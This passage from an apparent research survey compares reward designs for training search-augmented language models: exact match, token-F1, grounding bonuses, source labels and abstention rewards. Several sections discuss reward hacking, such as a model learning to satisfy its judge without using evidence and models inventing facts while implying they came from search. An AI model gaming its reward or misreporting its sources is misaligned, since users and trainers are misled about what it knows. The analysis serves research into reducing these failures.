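The trained models differed most clearly in how often they finished. On the four multi-hop sets, the models trained with exact match failed to complete 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the format floor. Most of these failures probably came from the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt, because hitting that limit and giving no usable answer almost always occurred together during training. Exact match gives 0 to both an unfinished attempt and a finished one with a wrong answer, so training rarely rewards a model for finishing if its answers are nearly always wrong.

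The format floor addresses this by giving a reward of 0.1 to wrong answers in the correct format. If four attempts earn that reward and a fifth runs out of tokens and gets 0, the unfinished attempt has an advantage of −2 and the others have +0.5, although none of the five found the answer.

Among completed attempts with two searches, the models trained with exact match answered 38.6% correctly, compared with 37.8% for token-F1 and 34.1% for token-F1 with the floor. This comparison is imperfect because models that finish more often also complete harder questions. Still, it suggests that exact match lowered overall accuracy mainly because the models left questions unanswered.

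At seed 42, Jayadas and colleagues also measured the share of answer words that appeared in the retrieved passages. It was 83.0% with token-F1 and 88.5% with the format floor. They suggest that the floor may encourage better grounded answers. But the share of attempts with a valid answer also rose, from 89.3% to 98.2%. If they counted attempts without an answer as having no supported words, the share among attempts that did answer would be about 93% without the floor and 90% with it. The floor would then have produced more answers without making each one better supported.

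### Models that stopped answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues got the opposite ranking from Jayadas and colleagues. They trained 3B and 7B models with PPO on the Search-R1 data, using the prompt without written reasoning. The plain token-F1 reward did worse than the exact-match reward at both sizes (28.8% versus 29.7% at 3B, and 39.1% versus 42.2% at 7B). At 7B, it also did worse when they scored the answers by token-F1 (47.1% versus 49.6%).

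The token-F1 runs were unstable. When a run collapsed, its overall score dropped sharply because more and more of the model's attempts ended without an answer. Accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly steady.

The model seems to have dropped right and wrong answers in similar proportions, and its output included no notice to the user that it lacked evidence. This was not cautious abstention, because leaving out only low-confidence answers would have made the model more accurate on the rest.

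Xu, Lu and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that a missing answer gets the same zero reward as a wrong one, so the model can avoid answering without penalty. This explains why the reward doesn't discourage missing answers on questions the model would get wrong. But it doesn't explain why training collapsed with token-F1 and not with exact match, which also gives both outcomes zero. Token-F1 should discourage missing answers more than exact match does, because it also rewards partly right answers. The cause may be how PPO behaves with token-F1, since Jayadas and colleagues used plain token-F1 with GRPO and saw no such collapse.

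Xu, Lu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. This stabilised training and raised average exact match to 42.9% at 7B and 32.1% at 3B, which were 0.7 and 2.4 points higher than with the exact-match reward. The 7B lead could be due to chance, but the 3B lead is more convincing.

### Why the studies disagree

Song and colleagues compared the two rewards when they developed R1-Searcher, and training with token-F1 gave much better results. The table shows their result alongside the others. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different test sets and measures.

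| Study | Model and algorithm | Exact-match reward | Token-F1 reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B, Reinforce++ | 39.7% | 60.6% | Answer contains the reference, three sets |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | 7B, PPO | 42.2% | 39.1% | Exact match, seven sets |
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | 3B, PPO | 29.7% | 28.8% | Exact match, seven sets |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B, GRPO | 27.1% | 30.5% | Exact match, seven sets |

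The 21-point gap in the first row is hard to attribute to partial credit alone, because the two rewards also differed in scale. Song and colleagues gave 1 for an exact match and −1 for anything else, while token-F1 ranged from 0 to 1. The gap also varied widely across test sets, from about three points on one to about 25 and 35 points on the other two. Song and colleagues report only one run per reward, so the exact-match run may have gone badly by chance.

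The rankings seem to disagree partly because of which runs kept producing answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues' token-F1 models stopped answering, and Jayadas and colleagues' exact-match models often ran out of tokens. In both studies, token-F1 did better than exact match once the reward also distinguished finished attempts from unfinished ones. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because token-F1 did better at 0.8B and in one of the two comparisons at 7B.

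*ZeroSearch* (2025) gives another reason to prefer token-F1. It reports that models trained with what it calls exact match wrote very long answers to increase the chance of including the right one. Strict exact match would reject such answers, so the reward was probably a more lenient check that the answer contained the reference. The paper also describes a format reward as unnecessary because the models already used the tags correctly.

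### What these rewards pay an ungrounded answer

Partial credit can also reward invented answers that are wrong. If a model invents the date "June 1978" and the reference is "June 1992", exact match gives it 0 but token-F1 gives it 0.5. In a group of five attempts where the other four score 0, the invented date would get an advantage of 2.

Rewards for finishing could also increase fabrication. A model that used to run out of tokens on a question now answers it, and may supply the missing facts from memory if its searches have failed. The lower accuracy of completed attempts under Jayadas and colleagues' format floor is consistent with this. In the attempts they read, the most common remaining failure was not identifying the person or thing that links one fact to the next. A model that has to answer anyway is likely to guess that link, but nobody judged whether these answers were grounded.

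Xu, Lu and colleagues penalize a model for never searching, but the penalty offers little protection because a single search of any kind avoids it. A model can search once, ignore the retrieved passages, answer correctly from memory and still earn the full reward.

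## Training experiments with rewards for using the evidence

A reward based on the final answer gives a grounded answer and a lucky guess the same score. Several groups have therefore added a grounding reward, which gives extra credit for reasoning or answers that the retrieved text supports. They usually keep it small so that training still mainly rewards correct answers. Under GRPO, the effect of a small grounding reward depends on how the other attempts at the same question scored.

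### What a bonus of 0.05 changes

Take the earlier group of five attempts, in which two right answers came from passages, one right answer came from memory, and two answers were wrong. Suppose each grounded right answer now earns a bonus of 0.05. The rewards are 1.05, 1.05, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.507. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{grounded}} = \frac{1.05 - 0.62}{0.507} = +0.85, \qquad A_{\text{ungrounded}} = \frac{1 - 0.62}{0.507} = +0.75, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.62}{0.507} = -1.22$$

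Without the bonus, all three right answers had an advantage of +0.82. With it, their advantages differ only slightly, and training still reinforces the ungrounded answer. The bonus would have to be larger than 1, more than the reward for the answer itself, to push the ungrounded answer below the group's average.

The outcome is very different if all five answers are right and three of them are grounded. The rewards are then 1.05 three times and 1 twice, with an average of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.0245:

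$$A_{\text{grounded}} = \frac{1.05 - 1.03}{0.0245} = +0.82, \qquad A_{\text{ungrounded}} = \frac{1 - 1.03}{0.0245} = -1.22$$

Training now discourages the ungrounded answers as strongly as it discouraged the wrong ones in the first group. The size of the bonus makes no difference here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.5 would give the same advantages. Cheng and colleagues prove this more generally for groups in which every attempt is right and uses search at equal cost. Their formula for the standard deviation is slightly different and would give the ungrounded answers an advantage of −1.10 instead of −1.22.

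A small grounding bonus under GRPO therefore mainly affects training on questions that the model already answers correctly every time. It has little effect on hard questions, where a lucky guess scores well above four failed attempts.

With an answer reward alone, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If wrong answers can also earn the bonus, three grounded failures in such a group would each get +0.82 and two ungrounded ones would each get −1.22. The model could learn something useful from this, but it also reinforces reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

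PPO does not rescale rewards within a group, so a bonus of 0.05 stays at a twentieth of the answer reward on every question.

### VERITAS: a small reward for faithful reasoning

VERITAS, the training method from Xu, Wu and colleagues, uses PPO and adds two of their faithfulness scores to the Search-R1 reward:

$$R = 1.0 \times \text{exact match} + 0.05 \times \text{information-think} + 0.02 \times \text{think-answer}$$

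Their distilled 14-billion-parameter reward model supplies the information-think term, and the substring match supplies the think-answer term. They gave think-search faithfulness a weight of zero because existing models already scored well on it and another weight would need tuning.

If each term runs from 0 to 1, a right answer earns between 1 and 1.07 and a wrong answer earns at most 0.07. Performance fell when the researchers raised the faithfulness weights above 0.05. They attribute the drop to the model optimizing too heavily for faithfulness.

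A smaller reward model may be enough. In a preliminary comparison with fewer labels, a fine-tuned 4B model agreed with Claude on 86.1% of steps and the 14B model on 87.5%.

In early experiments, including the extra terms from the first step raised faithfulness but slightly lowered accuracy. Xu, Wu and colleagues suspected that the model was settling on one way of reasoning before it had tried enough others. In the final recipe, the model trains on exact match alone for the first epoch (one pass through the training questions). The faithfulness weights then rise steadily from zero over the next half epoch and stay at full strength for the rest of training.

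VERITAS trained the 7B base model with the Search-R1 questions, retriever and text collection. The table compares the released Search-R1 model with the version of VERITAS that adds only the information-think term.

| Test set | Information-think, Search-R1 | Information-think, VERITAS | Exact match, Search-R1 | Exact match, VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.2% | 93.3% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
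| TriviaQA | 74.5% | 82.1% | 64.1% | 65.0% |
| PopQA | 69.5% | 81.9% | 45.0% | 46.3% |
| HotpotQA | 61.4% | 71.8% | 43.7% | 44.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.9% | 35.4% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| MuSiQue | 44.2% | 49.0% | 20.1% | 20.6% |
| Bamboogle | 65.1% | 74.4% | 42.5% | 45.6% |
| Average | 60.8% | 69.7% | 43.1% | 44.7% |

Adding the think-answer term to the information-think term improved neither information-think faithfulness (69.3%) nor accuracy (44.5%). It also barely changed think-answer faithfulness, the score it rewards, which rose from 80.8% to 86.9% with the information-think term alone and to 87.0% with both.

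The gains in accuracy and faithfulness mostly came on different test sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose by 4.2 points, its largest gain in the table, while information-think faithfulness rose by half a point. On Natural Questions, faithfulness rose by 17 points and accuracy by less than half a point. Xu, Wu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more correct answers, but if that were the main reason for the higher accuracy, we would expect the two to rise on the same test sets.

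The accuracy gain looks repeatable but small. Three further training runs of this version averaged 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. However, the comparison uses only one Search-R1 model, and Xu, Lu and colleagues' own run of that recipe scored almost three points lower. The gain of about 1.5 points could therefore fall within the normal variation between Search-R1 runs.

### Whether the model learned to satisfy its judge

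A more basic problem with the faithfulness gains is that the same distilled model produced both VERITAS's training rewards and its faithfulness scores. Xu, Wu and colleagues write that they designed their evaluation to avoid this circularity, but the separate judge they cite, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only the existing search models.

Because the judging prompt is so loose, a search model might learn to raise its score without using its evidence any better, by opening each step with a remark about the search results and then adding a fact from memory. This would be reward hacking, in which a model learns to increase its reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted.

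The distilled model is also less accurate on unfamiliar styles of reasoning. When judging the Search-R1 version with a format reward on Natural Questions, it passed a share of steps about ten percentage points higher than Claude did, slightly more than VERITAS's average gain of nine. If VERITAS also changed how the model writes, part of its average gain could come from the same error. The 17-point gain on Natural Questions would be harder to explain this way.

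A substring match that doesn't depend on the distilled model also improved on multi-hop questions. With only the information-think term, the share of answers that appeared in the last reasoning step rose from 64.4% to 87.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 67.0% to 81.9% on MuSiQue, but fell by four or five points on TriviaQA and PopQA. Training therefore changed how the model reasons on multi-hop questions, and the change wasn't limited to raising the reward model's scores. But the match doesn't check the reasoning against the passages, so it can't show that the reasoning became better grounded.

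Xu, Wu and colleagues also trained a version with the information-think reward at full weight from the start.

| | Search-R1 | VERITAS, delayed reward | VERITAS, reward from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-think, average | 60.8% | 69.7% | 76.6% |
| Information-think, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.9% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Information-think, MuSiQue | 44.2% | 49.0% | 61.9% |
| Exact match, average | 43.1% | 44.7% | 43.3% |

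They describe the last column as reward hacking because faithfulness rose while accuracy fell compared with the delayed version. The training curves offer some support for this, since the model's output became less varied and the model stayed closer to its starting point.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence of hacking, though. The model was as accurate as Search-R1, and more than half of its shortfall against the delayed version comes from Bamboogle, where it trailed by 5.6 points, or seven questions. On the other six sets, it averaged 43.9%, against 44.6% for the delayed version and 43.2% for Search-R1. If its faithfulness score is real, this may be the more useful model for a reader who wants to check the reasoning. Having people read a sample of its steps would be a better test than accuracy, but Xu, Wu and colleagues don't report doing this.

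VERITAS also didn't measure fabrication, and a model can raise its information-think score just by discussing evidence it used to skip. The training probably makes the reasoning easier to follow, but we can't tell from the results whether the model invents fewer facts.

### SOAR: recalled facts in a separate stream

Huang and colleagues did measure fabrication, and their method, SOAR, changes what the model sees as well as what it earns.

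Whenever a SOAR model writes a search query, the retriever returns three passages, as in Search-R1. In parallel, a program sends the query to the same model without the reasoning so far, so that any answer the model already favors doesn't influence what it recalls. The program requests a fixed number of one-sentence facts and instructs the model to list only those it is confident about.

Both results go back into the trajectory, with the recalled facts labelled "internal" and the passages labelled "external". The model reasons about them and can search again, up to five times in all. Just before answering, it must write "internal" or "external" to show which source it relied on.

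The reward is

$$R = \text{exact match} + 0.2 \times \text{format} + 0.1 \times \text{source match}$$

The source match is 1 if the answer agrees with the stream the model declared, and 0 otherwise. A program checks this by comparing text. Huang and colleagues also tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the checker, but it raised average accuracy only from 41.6% to 41.9%, so they kept the cheaper text comparison. They don't report whether using Opus lowered fabrication.

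The source match treats memory and passages equally. On the Louisiana Purchase question, a model that answered "Paris" would earn the full 1.3 points whether it recalled the answer and declared "internal" or read it in a passage and declared "external". The model loses 0.1 points if it names the passages as its source when only its memory contained the answer, which is the mistake Search-R1 made. Rewarding the correct source is sensible because the reader of a trajectory needs to know where a fact came from.

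However, the check covers only the final answer, and each attempt gets a single label. On a multi-hop question, a model could take a director's name from memory and the birthplace from a passage, then label the attempt "external" and receive the bonus. The text comparison is even weaker on questions that name both possible answers. In the film comparison, both streams are likely to contain the title of whichever film the model picks, regardless of what the model has learned about the release dates.

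Huang and colleagues tested the two parts of SOAR on the 3B base model. Two versions used the new workflow, with its separate streams and declared source, but only the second also had the source-match reward.

| Version | Fabrication, all attempts | Fabrication, right answers | Fabrication, wrong answers | Exact match, multi-hop average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 7.57% | 24.14% | 29.4% |
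| New workflow | 6.75% | 2.75% | 10.79% | 31.9% |
| New workflow and source-match reward | 4.05% | 1.34% | 6.92% | 33.3% |

Fabrication fell by 12.03 points in total, and 9.33 of those points, or about 78%, came with the workflow. In relative terms, the workflow removed 58% of the fabrication, and the reward removed 40% of what remained. Huang and colleagues call the reward "the primary driver" of faithful reasoning, but in their own results the workflow reduced fabrication more by both measures.

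The workflow also accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy on multi-hop questions. Across all seven test sets, the full method averaged 41.4% at 3B, compared with 38.6% for AutoRefine, the best of the earlier methods. At 7B it averaged 44.8%, compared with 42.5%. On WebWalkerQA, where the 7B model searched the live web, SOAR answered 25.2% of questions correctly and Search-R1 answered 21.1%.

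Huang and colleagues checked SOAR's advantage at 3B with four random seeds and report a lead of 4.7 points over Search-R1. The SOAR figures in that check are identical to those for the version trained with Claude as the checker. The standard version's figures would give a lead of about 4.5 points, so the mix-up makes little difference to the result. The seeds changed only how the trained models sampled their answers, so the check doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

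### Recalled facts in the text that the judge saw

The low fabrication rate depends on whether the GPT judge saw SOAR's recalled facts alongside the passages. SOAR's training prompt and the trajectory in the paper's appendix both put the recalled facts and passages together in the information block, and Huang and colleagues describe no step that removes the recalled facts before judging.

If those facts stayed in, the judge could label a statement that SOAR made from memory as grounded, even though the same statement from Search-R1 would count as fabrication. The workflow could therefore lower the measured fabrication rate even if the model relied on its memory as often as before.

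This problem affects the comparison between Search-R1 and the new workflow, where 78% of the reduction occurred. It does not affect the comparison between the two SOAR versions in the same way, because both have recalled facts in the block. The reward's effect is therefore smaller than the workflow's but better supported. It is a drop in statements with no basis in either stream, not necessarily in statements from memory.

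Some of the first reduction is probably real. SOAR became more accurate on the multi-hop questions, where Search-R1 has the most gaps to fill, and in the film example its model searched again when no passage confirmed the date it had recalled. Deleting the "internal" facts from the finished trajectories and rerunning the judge could separate the real reduction from the effect of the definition, with no new training.

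There is also a case for treating labelled memory more leniently. Readers know to doubt the film's 1978 release date if the model says it came from memory, but not if the model says "I found". This helps only people who read the trajectory, because the final answer doesn't label the individual facts behind it.

### Human checks of a reward for evidence

Cheng and colleagues had people judge whether the retrieved text supported their models' answers, evidence that is missing for both VERITAS and SOAR.

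Their method, Search-G1, rewards a model when its answer depends on the retrieved text. To test this, they delete the passages from a finished trajectory, keep the reasoning, and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, it depended on the passages. Repeating this for every training attempt would take a lot of compute, so they train a small classifier to predict the result from the model's internal activations, as a score $d$ between 0 and 1. A second classifier estimates from the prompt how likely the model is to answer correctly without searching, giving a score $b$.

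The rewards are as follows.

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer after searching | 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b), minus 0.02 for more than one search |
| Right answer without searching | 1 + 0.5 × b |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 0.05 |
| Invalid output | −0.1 |

If the model probably doesn't know the answer ($b$ = 0.2) and searches once, a right answer that depends heavily on the passages ($d$ = 0.9) gets a reward of about 1.43, and one that hardly depends on them ($d$ = 0.1) gets about 1.05. In a group with two answers of the first kind, one of the second and two wrong answers, the advantage is +1.00 for each of the first kind and +0.39 for the second. With a bonus of 0.05, these advantages were +0.85 and +0.75.

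Search-G1 can use a much larger bonus than VERITAS partly because only correct answers can receive it. VERITAS rewards faithfulness whether or not the answer is correct, which may be why larger faithfulness weights hurt its performance.

Cheng and colleagues refitted both classifiers about every 25 updates because the model's activations change during training. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guessing. By the 150th update, a classifier for the 3B model's use of evidence scored 0.589 if left unchanged and 0.878 if refitted. A reward that starts out accurate can therefore become little better than guessing as the model changes. VERITAS's reward model scores text, which may change less than activations do, but that reward model stayed fixed while the model it scored changed.

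For the human check, three annotators labelled 180 correct answers from each 3B model, all from attempts that included a search, as fully, partly or not supported by the passages the model had retrieved. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79.

| Training method | Fully supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 47.2% | 35.6% | 17.2% |
| Search-G1 without the evidence reward | 45.0% | 36.7% | 18.3% |
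| Reward from a GPT-5 judge | 67.8% | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Search-G1 | 73.3% | 21.7% | 5.0% |

The unsupported share fell by more than two thirds compared with Search-R1, and it returned to Search-R1's level when Cheng and colleagues removed the evidence reward. With 180 answers per model, the difference between 9 unsupported answers and Search-R1's 33 is unlikely to be due to chance. The training didn't use the annotators' labels or criteria, so the model couldn't have learned to satisfy this particular test. This is good evidence that a grounding reward can reduce fabrication in a small search model's correct answers.

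The results are closer in the comparison with the GPT-5 judge, which read each finished attempt during training and scored how well the evidence supported it. The gap between 9 unsupported answers and 15 could be chance. On 600 shared questions from Natural Questions, the two models gave correct and grounded answers about equally often (36.0% and 35.5%). The main advantage of the classifiers is that training doesn't need calls to an outside judge.

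The annotators judged 17.2% of Search-R1's right answers to be unsupported, which falls between the conflicting earlier estimates of 7.57% from the GPT judge and 23.1% from string matching. This again suggests that the GPT judge was lenient, although the comparison is inexact because Cheng and colleagues trained their Search-R1 with an added bonus of 0.5 for right answers without a search.

Partly supported answers affect the total even more. They include answers whose passages cover only some of the links in a multi-hop chain, so the model must have supplied or guessed the rest. Counting them as fabrication raises the rate among right answers from 17% to about 53% for Search-R1 and from 5% to 27% for Search-G1. Search-G1 has the lower rate either way.

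The annotators looked only at right answers, so it is still unknown how much Search-G1 reduces fabrication in wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found about three times as much fabrication in Search-R1's wrong answers as in its right ones.

### What happens when the passage changes

Cheng and colleagues also replaced the correct answer in the retrieved passages with a false one and had the models answer again. On Natural Questions, the 3B Search-R1 kept its original answer in 4.9% of cases and Search-G1 in 3.4%. At 7B the figures were 4.6% and 2.8%.

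Even without a grounding reward, the model nearly always changes its answer when the passage changes. This fits the idea that models rewarded only for correct answers will use a passage that contains the answer, and that most fabrication happens when no passage does. The test can't prove this, because it also counts a change when the altered text confuses the model and it gives neither its original answer nor the one in the altered passage.

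Search-G1 was also more accurate than Search-R1, scoring 45.3% compared with 35.2% on Natural Questions at 3B. But Cheng and colleagues trained a separate model for each test set. The 3B model trained on Natural Questions led the matching Search-R1 model by less than one point on each of the other three sets, and all three leads could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the improvement in answer support carries over to new kinds of questions any better than the improvement in accuracy does.

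### Checking a whole response for contradictions

A grounding reward can also compare a response with documents that the model never saw. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied such a reward to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The models answer from memory, and search is used only to compute the reward.

Each training prompt comes with up to ten web pages collected in advance. When the model responds, a program selects the eight most relevant excerpts from these pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether they contradict the response. The reward is 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, regardless of the response's length.

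In long responses, this reduced the share of false claims by about 39% for the 8B model and 43% for the 4B model. In short answers where the 8B model could also say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on the two test sets, but these figures appear to be percentage points, since their average matches the 33-point drop.

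Chen, Asai and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing reward to make reward hacking harder. A graded reward, based on the share of a response's claims that the documents support, lets a model gain partial credit through style changes that make more of its claims pass. In their comparison, both rewards reduced false claims, but the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, fell by 22.8% with the graded reward and 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward. The larger drop is clearer evidence that a factuality reward can damage a model than the small accuracy differences in VERITAS.

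The method has a different weakness, which is that it penalizes only statements the documents contradict, not those they fail to support. If a model invents a detail about an obscure person and none of the excerpts mention it, the response still earns full marks. A search model would also go unpenalized for answering that the Louisiana Purchase was signed in Paris, even if it falsely claimed to have read this in its results. Search-G1 and VERITAS, by contrast, are meant to make a model use the documents it has retrieved.

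Huang and colleagues group *KnowRL* (2025), another method of training for factuality, with methods that use outside models or rules to verify a model's output. Training for a search model could in principle combine such a check with a reward for using the passages it retrieves, since a response can be true without being supported by those passages, or supported by a passage that is false.

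## Training experiments with rewards for admitting ignorance

Search-G1 and VERITAS reward a model for using the evidence it finds, but neither rewards it for admitting that it found none. When every search fails, "I don't know" is the only response that doesn't depend on memory or a guess. Several groups have tried rewarding this response directly. The main difficulty is that models then abstain on questions they could have answered.

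### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Let $p$ be the chance that a guess is right and $r$ the reward for abstaining. A guess earns $p$ on average, so guessing pays whenever

$$p > r$$

With an exact-match reward, abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". If abstaining scores 0.5, it has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below one half. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies models that can stop partway through their reasoning, adjusts the reward for abstaining to control how often the model abstains.

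A penalty for wrong answers can have the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0, guessing again has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p$ is above one half. This works only if the penalty doesn't apply to abstentions. Song and colleagues' exact-match reward deducted a point for any response that didn't match the correct answer, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer.

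GRPO's rescaling complicates this arithmetic. If four of five attempts are wrong and the fifth abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of 2 whether its reward is 0.5 or 0.05. A single right answer among four wrong ones would get the same advantage. Even a tiny reward therefore pushes the model strongly towards abstaining on questions it always gets wrong.

### Fewer abstentions after search training

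Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary search training makes a model less willing to abstain. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the ReSearch model trained from it, and instructed both to answer "I don't know" if their reasoning could not solve the question. The published percentages fit a validation set of 80 questions, 20 from each of the four multi-hop sets, which gives these counts:

| | Before search training | After search training |
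|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 33 (41.25%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Wrong answers | 32 (40%) | 36 (45%) |
| "I don't know" | 15 (18.75%) | 3 (3.75%) |
| Precision | 50.8% | 53.2% |
| Reliability | 49.0% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 3.65% for the last abstention rate, which is probably a slip, since 3 out of 80 is 3.75%.

The drop from 15 abstentions to 3 is too large to be due to chance, even with so few questions, but the rise from 32 wrong answers to 36 could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that training weakened the model's awareness of its limits. However, the trained model also answered eight more questions correctly, and some of the earlier abstentions may have been on questions it later learned to solve. The reliability score also rose, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the lost bonus for abstaining.

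The comparison also covers only one pair of models. ReSearch's training rewarded it for following a particular prompt, so it may simply have been less responsive to an instruction added afterwards.

A search engine can reduce abstention even without further training. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of these were about future events, some had a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some left out a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, without saying whether the country or the US state). Each model answered with and without access to Wikipedia.

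| Model | Right on answerable questions, without search | With search | Abstained on unanswerable questions, without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 49.1% |
| Average of all nine | 55.5% | 68.8% | 53.6% | 47.7% |

The paper gives 54.7% as the average abstention rate without search, but the nine rates it lists average 53.6%.

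Search improved every model's answers, but its harm to abstention varied much more between models. Hermes3-3B accounts for more than half of the average fall, and the other eight models dropped by only 2.5 points on average. None of the nine was trained by the Search-R1 method, so the result shows that search can make a small model much less likely to abstain, but not that it usually does.

How often models abstained depended heavily on the content of the retrieved passages. Xie and colleagues sorted the text retrieved for unanswerable questions by whether it seemed to support an answer or indicated that there was none. Six larger models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all of this evidence indicated that there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support one. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved text indicated that a question had no answer. Encyclopedias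 mostly record what people know, and don't have articles about missing information, such as the missing details about *Winds of the Pampas*.

A model can fail to abstain in this test without fabricating anything. For example, a model that answers "Tbilisi" to the Georgia question fails even if it read in a passage that Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia.

### A bonus that made the model give up

As a simple first remedy, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and added 0.5 to the reward for "I don't know", but only when no attempt in the group was right. The model learned to abstain instead of working on difficult questions, and its accuracy improved less than with the answer reward alone.

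The condition fails to prevent this because an untrained model gets many questions wrong that it could later learn to answer. When a group of responses contains no right answer, the bonus reinforces abstention. The model then tries to answer less often, so fewer groups contain a right answer and the bonus applies more often. If every response to a question is an abstention, the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no signal to start answering again.

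BAPO, which Liu and colleagues developed in response, keeps the 0.5 bonus and the condition but limits when the bonus applies. Early in training, the bonus is off unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses. It turns on fully once the validation score has not improved for about five steps. Even then, it stays off for any question whose eight attempts give at least four different answers, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model is still exploring. When a group contains neither a right answer nor an abstention, the program samples more attempts, for up to two further rounds.

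The 5% floor keeps abstentions from disappearing before the bonus starts. Without the floor, the 3B model had stopped abstaining by the end of training, because a bonus can only reinforce a response that the model still produces.

Partial credit can also block BAPO's bonus for abstaining. The answer reward is an F1 score, and BAPO gives the bonus only when every attempt in the group scores zero or less. If one attempt invents a date and gets only the month right, it earns partial credit, and the attempts that abstained get no bonus.

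### How many wrong answers BAPO prevented

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with BAPO on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They trained a second copy with plain GRPO and only the answer reward, keeping the other settings the same. The first four columns of numbers show the share of right answers, as judged by GPT-4.

| Test set | Search-R1 | ReSearch | GRPO | BAPO | BAPO, "I don't know" | BAPO, wrong |
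|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 13% | 29% |
| MuSiQue | 22.5% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 24% | 47% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 11% | 32% |
| Bamboogle | 52.0% | 54.4% | 57.6% | 57.6% | 6% | 36% |

The GRPO model is the fairest comparison because Search-R1 and ReSearch had different training data and ran with their original prompts, without the added instruction about abstaining. None of these models abstained on any test question.

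The first three test sets had 200 questions each and Bamboogle had 125, so the percentages can be converted to counts. Out of 725 questions, the GRPO model got 370 right and 355 wrong. The BAPO model got 361 right and 260 wrong, and abstained on the other 104. It gave 27% fewer wrong answers but also nine fewer right ones, though the drop in right answers could be due to chance. That is worthwhile for most uses, but the model still got nearly half of the MuSiQue questions wrong.

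The abstentions were also better targeted than random ones would be. For the 7B model, 76.7% of them were on questions that the GRPO model failed, while the GRPO model failed about 49% of all questions. On the *Winds of the Pampas* question, where a 14B model trained with GRPO had made up a director, the 14B BAPO model wrote that it had found only other films about the Pampas and answered "I don't know".

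Liu and colleagues used the 3B model to test which parts of BAPO mattered. The last column, which they don't report, is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Training of the 3B model | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Reliability | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 45.1% | 0% | 54.9% | 45.1% | −9.8 |
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 16.8% | 38.4% | 51.3% | 6.4 |
| No check for varied answers | 43.3% | 20.4% | 36.3% | 50.1% | 7.0 |
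| No check for varied answers, no early switch-off | 37.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% | 10.8 |
| 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 53.1% | 16.3% | 44.8% | 14.3 |

The early switch-off is the main reason accuracy is preserved. The check for varied answers makes a difference of only 1.5 points, which is probably within the variation between training runs.

Liu and colleagues treat the model in the last row as a failure, and it has the lowest reliability score in the table. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, it is the best model, because it gives less than half as many wrong answers as full BAPO. Full BAPO is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so a trivia app and a medical reference tool would need different models.

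### A different reward for each question

A fixed reward of 0.5 sets the same standard for every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, instead adjust the reward to how well the model can already answer each question. They first train a model without any reward for abstaining and measure its success rate $p$ on each training question, counting any rate below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is then

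$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values reduce the reward for abstaining. For a question with a 25% success rate, the abstention reward is 0.75 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.24 when $\gamma = 0.2$.

Guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p$ is above $r$. With a courage factor of 1, the model therefore does better to abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. With a factor of 0.2, that threshold is about 25%. During training, a program also compares the share of abstentions with the share that the estimates predict. It lowers the reward if the model abstains too often and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

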